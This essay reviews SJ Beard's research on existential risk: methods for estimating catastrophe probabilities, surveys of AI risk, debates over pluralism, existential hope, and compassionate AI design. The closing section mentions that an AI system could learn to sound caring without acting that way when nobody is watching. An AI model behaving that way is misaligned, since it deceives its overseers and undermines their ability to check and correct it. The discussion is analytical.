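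In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) ask what the study of existential risk can learn from climate research, which has far more data. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) combine research on how risk arises within global systems with research on the worst outcomes.

### Which risks should come first

Beard and Torres report three questions as an alternative to the effective altruists' "importance". The questions concern a risk's significance (its reach across the world and across generations), its urgency and its ineluctability (whether we can avoid facing it). A risk that we must almost certainly overcome to survive takes precedence over one that may never arise.

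This favours existing environmental and political problems over speculative technologies, but it still requires estimates of probability. Calling a risk unavoidable implies that it is very likely, and two risks can be equally urgent and unavoidable while one is much more likely to end in disaster.

### Where the probabilities come from

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. Some of these probabilities are frequencies, calculated from how often something has happened, and others are subjective degrees of belief. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

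Beard and colleagues, who first published the study in December 2019, judged the methods by four criteria:

- *Rigour* is how well a method uses the limited evidence, including evidence from different fields and new evidence.
- *Uncertainty* is how well it shows the doubt in a result and helps to correct bias.
- *Accessibility* is whether a small research group has the time and skill to use it.
- *Utility* is whether people find the results credible and can use them to choose policies.

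Beard and colleagues gave these scores, with an asterisk where they were less confident:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
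| Adapted large models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Beard and colleagues assessed the methods informally, so their table is itself a set of expert opinions. They also rated the methods in general, although their strongest criticism is that researchers often apply them badly.

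Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument, need almost no evidence. Researchers have used different versions to support very different conclusions, including a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Beard and colleagues still consider these arguments useful as a starting point, or "prior", which researchers can revise as they find evidence.

Extrapolation starts from past events. If large asteroids have hit the Earth at a certain average rate, we can expect them to keep hitting it at that rate. Deliberately simple "toy models" extend the method to events larger than any on record, using an assumed relationship between the size of events and how often they occur.

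A short record can easily mislead. If an impact of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in 100 years is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%, so most 100-year records would make the danger look smaller than it is. Counting near misses helps. But even a longer record could not include an event that had prevented humans from existing, because nobody would be here to study it.

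A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. At an "and" gate several things must fail together, and at an "or" gate one failure is enough. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If every failure comes from a power cut that disables both, they fail together one time in 100. Bayesian networks can handle shared causes like this because they record how the probability of each event depends on the others. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

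The most rigorous option is to adapt a large scientific model of, say, the climate or the spread of influenza. This takes great skill, and most such models are not designed for extreme cases, so it can be hard to tell a real danger from a fault in the model.

### How one guess can decide the answer

Many estimates multiply a chain of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a disaster needs four steps, and everyone agrees that the first three have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%. The probability that all three happen is then 10%. If experts' guesses for the last step range from 1% to 50%, the final answer ranges from 0.1% to 5%, a fiftyfold gap that agreement on the first three steps does not narrow.

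*Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) describes Martin Hellman's estimate of the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to a full nuclear war. Hellman counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, one of which did. He put the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that this use would lead to full-scale war. The result is a yearly chance of between one in 5,000 and one in 200.

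Rowe and Beard criticise Hellman for leaving out events such as the 1961 Berlin crisis to avoid seeming alarmist, but including them would not change his result, because five possible starting events with one crisis among them still give one crisis in 50 years. The two guesses at the end of his calculation matter much more. Participants in the Cuban crisis had put the chance of nuclear use as low as 1%, and Hellman raised this to 10% because they had not known about the Soviet battlefield weapons. With the 1% figure, his lower estimate would have been one in 50,000.

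Estimates of the risk that a laboratory will start an influenza pandemic differ even more. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby multiplied the rate of past laboratory infections by the chance that one would spread, and got 0.01% to 0.1% for each year a laboratory does the work. Ron Fouchier used the same simple model but allowed for extra safety measures. He did not know how much some of them reduced the risk, so he assumed a factor of at least ten. His highest figure was about three in a trillion per worker per year. According to Beard and colleagues, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million.

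### How to ask experts

When there is little data, researchers ask people for their estimates. Beard and colleagues rate individual opinion low on most criteria, partly because people are overconfident and like to defend figures they have published. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how unsure they are, but few who publish estimates report having had any.

Surveys can cancel out individual errors, provided that people make their judgements independently. This is unlikely if they attend the same conferences and read the same books. Averaging can also give inconsistent results. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone will build superintelligence, and the chance that it would then kill everyone. The first says 90% and 10%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, to each question is 50%, and multiplying the two medians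 gives an overall risk of 25%. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

Some methods give more weight to people with a good record, such as "superforecasters", who have repeatedly predicted world events better than others. Their accuracy falls noticeably for events more than a year away, and nobody can have a record of predicting human extinction. Prediction markets have a similar problem, since a trader who correctly bets on extinction cannot collect the winnings. Beard and colleagues suggest markets on near misses instead, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit.

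They most want to see structured elicitation used more, which is meant to improve experts' judgements before they are combined. In the Delphi technique, experts answer a set of questions and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts may then change their answers over one or more further rounds. In the newer IDEA protocol, experts argue directly but don't have to agree, and then submit their final estimates anonymously.

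The way an interviewer asks questions can matter as much as the number of rounds. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. Many said it couldn't happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and then what such a disease would have to be like. After this, only one still thought it impossible, and now argued that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

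Discussion can also push people towards the loudest or most extreme view, and it cannot supply missing evidence. Beard and colleagues think structured methods are still worthwhile, especially for AI, where most researchers have relied on simple surveys. They advise researchers to choose a method that suits their purpose and resources, and to explain their reasoning and how uncertain they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, states separately how likely something is and how confident its authors are in that judgement. Above all, Beard and colleagues want researchers to stop repeating weak estimates when better ones exist.

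### What the AI estimates measured

Rowe and Beard's working paper has an appendix that lists four estimates of the risk from AI:

- In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The result was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100.
- Vincent Müller and Bostrom invited 550 people with an interest in AI to answer a survey, and 170 did. Assuming that machines reach human-level intelligence, they gave an average chance of 18% that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".
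- Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong drew on earlier work and expert workshops in 2015, and gave a range of 0% to 10% for the next 100 years.
- Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

We cannot conclude that the second group was more than three times as worried as the fourth, because the 18% is a mean and the 5% is a median. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 95%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14%. The estimates also cover different periods, and only some assume that highly capable AI will exist. Rowe and Beard describe the 18% as a chance of extinction, although people can survive some existential catastrophes.

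### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, who heads the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, welcomed the study in a reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020). He argues that researchers cannot separate the probability of a catastrophe from the severity of the events that might cause it. Pamlin and Armstrong, for example, put the chance of a nuclear war that *could* start a chain of events leading to permanent collapse or extinction at 5% over 100 years, but the chance of a war that actually had that result at 0.005%, a thousand times lower. Severity is harder to judge when disasters unfold at different speeds or happen together, since a society already weakened by a pandemic might not recover from a war.

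Baum also finds that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be, so better estimates will usually take more work. This largely matches the table, where the three strongest methods all score low or very low for accessibility. The extra work is worthwhile only if the result could change what someone does, and Baum wants researchers to design their analyses to support decisions. In a note to colleagues, Baum wrote that many decisions could depend on how researchers quantify these risks.

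Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agree but raise three points. The first is that a term such as "existential catastrophe" can be either descriptive or normative, in which case it includes a value judgement. Whether everyone has died is a question of fact, but whether a surviving civilisation has lost most of its potential depends partly on what we think it ought to become. The later review *Extinction of the human species* avoids much of this difficulty by keeping as far as possible to what could cause extinction and how likely it is.

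Beard and colleagues also accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but think the field could easily improve on both. Their earlier study suggests that researchers could do this by explaining their reasoning or giving a range, which takes almost no effort.

Rowe and Beard's third point is that the right kind of estimate depends on its purpose. They cite the economist Nicholas Stern, whose 2006 review of climate change used a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century. Stern needed a figure to decide how much weight to give to future costs and benefits, and according to Rowe and Beard, he chose one that readers would not think too low. The figure should not appear in a table of forecasts because it was not meant as one.

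### A newer way to estimate the risk from AI

Some philosophers now estimate the risk from AI by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us, or we can reliably detect and disable dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The risk is about 6% if each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, and about 66% if that chance is 90%.

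Beard and colleagues have not rated this method, but their criteria suggest some scores. Its rigour is low to medium, because anyone can inspect the steps and replace a number, but the numbers are still guesses. It handles uncertainty poorly unless people give a range for each step and consider that the failures may be connected. For example, countries that are racing too hard to agree on a ban may also be careless about detecting dangerous systems. Accessibility is high, because the calculation takes a few minutes. Utility is perhaps medium, because the four possibilities require different policies and the method shows which one a person is relying on. A Delphi panel that estimated each step separately would improve the method's rigour and handling of uncertainty, but make it somewhat less accessible.

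## Pluralism, existential hope and artificial intelligence

Researchers who study existential risk often speak for humanity as a whole, but they are a small and unusual part of it. Most of them work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding has come from very rich donors. Beard supports pluralism, which means that the field should hold many methods, values and perspectives and let them disagree constructively. The case for it can be put like this:

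1. A global catastrophe would affect everyone, and researchers advise governments on how to prevent one.
2. The researchers come from a narrow section of humanity, and the most influential of them hold values that most people probably do not share.
3. Those values affect what they count as a catastrophe, which risks they study and what they recommend.
4. The field will therefore overlook some dangers, and may recommend harmful remedies, unless it brings in other people and other approaches.

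### How values enter the definition of risk

Cremer and Kemp (2024) develop this argument in detail in *Democratising Risk*. They call the field's original and most influential paradigm the "Techno-Utopian Approach". It combines transhumanism and total utilitarianism with strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we may have to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very long run.

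In 2013 Bostrom restated his four endings in terms of "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. His definition of existential catastrophe therefore covers both a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress and a nuclear war that kills everyone next year. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it odd to treat these outcomes as morally equivalent. This is slightly unfair to Bostrom, since a definition can cover two outcomes without implying they are equally bad. But the definition does depend on a view of what humanity ought to become, as Beard and colleagues pointed out in their exchange with Baum.

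Their evidence that these values are unusual is weaker. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some of whom are total utilitarians. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. This shows who joined the association, but not how many other people would agree with its members, which Cremer and Kemp admit nobody knows. Philosophers do not agree on any moral theory, so a field that relied on a rival theory would have the same problem.

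Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be correct. They object to letting a small group act on such a view when so much is uncertain, and they point out that the group already has influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risk, and a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, passes researchers' advice to the British government. They warn of "response risk", in which a remedy for one threat does more harm than good. For example, a government that believed 10³⁸ future lives were at stake might think almost any restriction on living people justified.

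They also criticise technological determinism, the belief that people cannot change the course of technology. A researcher who believes this will look for ways to make a dangerous technology safer but is unlikely to ask whether anyone should build it.

Their main remedy is to separate the study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and from debates about which societies are best. They also want researchers to state their assumptions, learn from fields such as disaster risk reduction, and let the public help judge which risks are worth taking, preferably after discussion and not just through surveys. The separation can only be partial, because someone still has to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe "global", but people are more likely to agree about that than about the value of posthuman life.

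### Two collections of research

Beard has edited two books that try to put pluralism into practice. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) commissioned 11 introductory essays for *The Era of Global Risk* on how to study and manage global risks, including environmental breakdown, new technologies, natural disasters and nuclear weapons. Beard's fellow editors were the astronomer Martin Rees, the engineer Catherine Richards and the science diplomat Clarissa Rios Rojas. Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke wrote the chapter on military AI. In the preface to the book, which marked CSER's tenth anniversary, Rees asks scientists to help governments tell serious dangers from science fiction, and social scientists to help us imagine how people could flourish in an "AI-dominated world". In *Afterword*, Beard explains that the book came out of a CSER programme to develop and refine a systematic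 approach to global risk.

The second book, *An Anthology of Global Risk*, has 23 research chapters, including "Democratising Risk". Beard and Tom Hobson begin their introduction with the great flood, a story told in many cultures, in which a god sends one disaster to punish humanity and one man who has been warned saves his family in a boat. They think this story still shapes how people imagine catastrophe. Some expect a hastily built AI to wipe us out, some talk about climate change as a punishment, and some hope to survive a nuclear winter in a bunker. Beard and Hobson would like more stories in which harm builds up slowly from blameless human behaviour and people survive by making everyone more resilient, though they admit that these are not such good stories.

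One chapter shows what this change of approach can achieve. Lara Mani and colleagues compared the locations of active volcanoes with those of important factories and transport routes. They found that a fairly small eruption near these sites could cause harm around the world, a risk that researchers would miss if they looked only for the most explosive volcanoes.

Three chapters deal with AI:

- Shahar Avin surveys ways to explore possible futures for AI, from science fiction and economics to exercises that bring different groups together. He thinks role-playing exercises have the most room for further work.
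- Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone combine several methods to identify early warning signs, or "canaries", that AI may be about to transform society. The aim is to give governments time to prepare.
- Amritha Jayanti and Avin simulate an inquiry into a death caused by an autonomous weapon. They conclude that a policy is likely to be inadequate if it relies on a narrow idea of "human control", and that responsibility must be shared more widely.

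Beard also worked with Rick Davies, Hobson and Mani on a chapter about ParEvo, a method for exploring the future in groups. Participants write alternative stories, which branch as people choose which ones to continue, and the group then evaluates the results. The method can bring up possibilities that a panel of specialists would not have considered, but it does not show how likely they are. Beard and Hobson see the lack of probabilities as an advantage. People often ask them what we should worry about most, and they think the question wrongly assumes that we can survive only by predicting the right disaster. But a government with a limited budget needs some idea of the probabilities to decide what to prepare for first.

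The *Anthology* covers a wide range of methods and subjects but a narrower range of opinions. Most of its authors work at or with CSER. It includes Cremer and Kemp's attack on the Techno-Utopian Approach but no chapter dedicated to defending that approach.

### The 2023 statement and its critics

In May 2023, CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on pluralism. Eighteen participants, including Beard, then signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, written mainly by Gideon Futerman of Oxford. They give four reasons for pluralism. There is too little evidence to show that any one approach is best. People who disagree can discover things that none of them would have found alone. Reducing risk is often a political task, which needs broad coalitions. And nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right.

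The case for pluralism is strongest where evidence is scarce, and it should get weaker as researchers learn more. Suppose there are three possible approaches, each with a one in three chance of being right, and four researchers are enough to find most of what an approach can reveal. If 12 researchers all choose the same approach, they have a one in three chance of success, but if they split into three teams, one for each approach, one team will almost certainly succeed. Splitting up would be a mistake, however, if one approach had a 95% chance of being right and it took 12 people to make progress.

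The signatories also disagree with Cremer and Kemp, who want to keep ethics out of the definition of existential risk. The signatories accept several definitions, including Bostrom's, and say that existential risk is "deeply bound up with our normative beliefs". They think that people who define it differently can still work together. This approach is more inclusive but makes findings harder to compare, since two researchers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a risk is existential.

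When Futerman posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers found it too vague. One wanted a list of neglected views that deserve more attention and a list of those that deserve to be neglected. Futerman replied that the signatories had kept the statement vague so that people who disagreed about the details could sign. He then suggested that researchers could start from vulnerabilities instead of hazards, map how disasters spread to find the best places to intervene, or study how to weaken the organisations that create the most risk. He also suggested that if specialists in AI and geoengineering had talked to each other more, the field would have considered a pause in AI development much earlier.

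John Halstead, another participant in the discussion, objected that the claim "differences are a strength", taken literally, would mean that the field needs more homophobes and more people who want China to invade Taiwan. He argued that since the signatories do not want that, they should give readers a test for which differences are good. Futerman agreed that the field should exclude racists, because racism drives other people away, but he expected a more diverse community to work out the other limits for itself. His answer suggests a reasonable test, that the field should exclude people who prevent others from taking part, but this does not help decide which methods to accept. Futerman asked why the field should leave out people who think God will bring about the apocalypse, and had no firm answer.

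Another objection was that the more qualities funders look for in a researcher or project, the less weight they can give to any one of them. The signatories had already accepted that pluralism would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder to agree on priorities. Futerman added that it need not be expensive. A programme that funds geoengineering research in developing countries had built what he called the world's largest team in that field for what he believed was less than the budget of one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

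A reader who knew CSER well said that even in a centre that welcomes unorthodox views, the people who promote theirs most loudly can crowd out the rest. Futerman agreed, and said this was why the signatories wanted to spread power over funding more widely. That would help people who lack money, but quieter people might still go unheard.

### The 2024 statement of principles

Beard also signed *Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival*, which CSER (2024) published in March. Its 27 signatories include Cremer's co-author Luke Kemp, but also Toby Ord, whose definition of existential risk Cremer and Kemp criticise, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn.

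Beard gives historical examples of response risk. Eminent academics once warned that hundreds of millions of people were doomed to die in famines, and others that humanity was "degenerating". The campaigns that followed greatly harmed people whom the campaigners thought unfit to make their own decisions about having children. These examples should make Beard's colleagues careful about some of their own concerns. Kuhlemann's paper on "unsexy" risks, which Beard recommends, includes overpopulation among them. Kuhlemann may be right about the risk, but anyone who takes it up needs to consider how governments might respond.

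Halstead asked how researchers following the earlier statement could respect both expert knowledge and majority opinion, since most people might one day reject climate science. The 2024 signatories also help with this problem by giving experts and the public different roles. Scientists identify and measure a threat, using peer review, and everyone has a say in how society responds. They also think that people who have suffered from past mistakes, or who are most at risk now, have special expertise. This division works well for questions such as how fast the sea is rising, but less well for AI, because experts disagree about the size of the danger and nobody can measure it directly.

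### What Beard means by hope

Broad participation needs people who believe their efforts could make a difference. In the On What Matters interview *The Heart of Effective Altruism with Dr. SJ Beard*, Beard said that "what we believe we can achieve" motivates us much more than what we think we ought to do. In *Existential Hope*, Beard (2025) connects the threats to our survival with "existential anxiety", the struggle to find meaning in a complex and dehumanising world. Beard's answer to both is for people to stop feeling powerless as individuals and look for shared hopes and collective wisdom.

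Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, distinguishes this hope from cheerfulness and optimism. It takes courage to confront our problems, curiosity about them, and enough compassion to work with others on solving them.

Beard's existential hope is an attitude, so people can have it before anything has improved. Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant something very different when they introduced the term. Suppose that a good future is worth 100 points and any other future is worth nothing. If a new treaty raises the chance of a good future from 10% to 50%, it raises the expected value from 10 points to 50. The treaty is then an existential hope in their sense, even if everyone remains gloomy. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes new technologies, uses the term in another way. *What if the future could actually be good?*, a newsletter from its Existential Hope programme, describes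 existential hope as the belief that we can build a future in which humanity flourishes, based on what science, technology and human effort can achieve.

Beard and Hobson had already raised the idea at the end of their introduction to the *Anthology*. They write that every species eventually dies out, so our extinction would not be remarkable. But they add that we could become the first species on Earth to create the conditions for its own extinction and then choose to do something else.

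### The case against utopia

One chapter of *Existential Hope* is titled "Utopia is a Dangerous Place". Beard discussed the idea in February 2026 on Foresight Institute's *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, suggesting that aiming for a "happy ever after" may be dangerous and that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire. Beard's view differs somewhat from that of their hosts. According to Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast*, the programme maps "the futures worth aiming for" and the breakthroughs needed to reach them.

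Pursuing a utopia could be dangerous. If the goal is perfect and will last for ever, almost any sacrifice can seem worthwhile, and anyone who objects seems to be standing in the way of everyone's happiness. People who want to leave the world somewhat better than they found it cannot justify as much sacrifice. They also get to see the results and can correct their mistakes.

But small improvements can add up to a disaster. Suppose that each generation uses up a tenth of the soil it inherits and becomes richer by doing so. Each might think it had made progress, yet after seven generations less than half the soil would be left. To avoid this, we would have to count what we pass on as part of how well we are doing, which requires some idea of what later generations will need. The podcast also covers this problem, and its topics, as listed in Foresight Institute's *How your personal moral compass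 helps you build a better world*, include what it means to "get better" and whether gradual improvement, or "protopia", is enough. It discusses "viatopia" as an alternative, a state from which humanity could reach a great future without having to decide now what that future should be.

Cherry, Dean of Chapel at King's College, Cambridge, calls the book "remarkably lucid" and praises its clear summaries of difficult ideas. He is surprised that it makes so little use of religious stories about the end of the world and is so critical of heroic action. But he welcomes its ending, in which Desmond Tutu explains *ubuntu*, an African idea of belonging and community. He agrees with Beard that the forces threatening humanity are already dehumanising the most vulnerable people.

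Cherry concludes that the important question is "not the end of the human species, but the end of humanity", by which he means our ability to love one another. This view shares a difficulty with Bostrom's definition. If humanity could end in this sense while people survived, whether it had ended would depend on our values. The difficulty remains even though Beard's values are much more widely shared than the wish to become posthuman.

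### Can a sense of right and wrong guide global decisions?

In the podcast, Beard argues that people can use their personal sense of right and wrong to improve the world, and discusses the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The story shows that one person's judgement can matter a great deal, but it is unusual because Petrov faced a single decision with obvious moral significance. We also remember him because he turned out to be right. If an officer had followed his conscience and been wrong, there might have been no survivors to record it.

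Beard and Hobson argue that many global risks come from ordinary behaviour that does not feel wrong. Someone who pays into a pension may not know that the fund invests in companies that make a catastrophe more likely. A sense of right and wrong can give that person a reason to care, but they will need research to find out what the fund does and an organisation to help them change it.

In the last chapter of the *Anthology*, Kemp, Beard and colleagues offer a way to do this by studying how campaigners can influence large institutional investors. These investors own shares in so much of the economy that a global catastrophe would hurt them wherever it began, which gives them financial as well as ethical reasons to reduce the risk. Campaigners motivated by personal morality can use this research to decide where to act.

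### Compassionate AI and public decisions

Beard takes a similar view of AI safety, suggesting in the podcast that it may be safer to build AI with compassion and curiosity about human values than to give it a rigid list of rules. Rules fail in unforeseen situations. For example, an AI that must never deceive anyone could not help plan a surprise party, while one that must always obey its user might help a stalker. A compassionate system would have a reason to treat these cases differently, and a curious one would try to find out what the people involved wanted.

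There are also reasons to keep some rules. It is much easier to check whether a system has broken a rule than whether it is compassionate, because a system could learn to sound caring without acting that way when nobody is watching. Compassion can also lead someone to override people's wishes for their own good. A sensible compromise would be to rely on character for most decisions and keep a few fixed rules for cases where one mistake could be catastrophic, such as requests for help making a biological weapon.

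Curiosity about human values will also reveal that people disagree. A system that learns mainly from its developers or its heaviest users may pick up the values of an unrepresentative group. This is one reason Beard wants a broad mix of people to contribute to decisions about AI, drawing on their everyday experience as well as expert advice.

The practical difficulty is that it can take months to bring together a representative group of citizens and give them time to learn about a question, and by then the technology may have changed. Cremer and Whittlestone's early warning signs could help, because citizens could decide in advance how to respond to a particular sign, such as with an independent inspection or a pause in development. Governments could then act as soon as the sign appeared.
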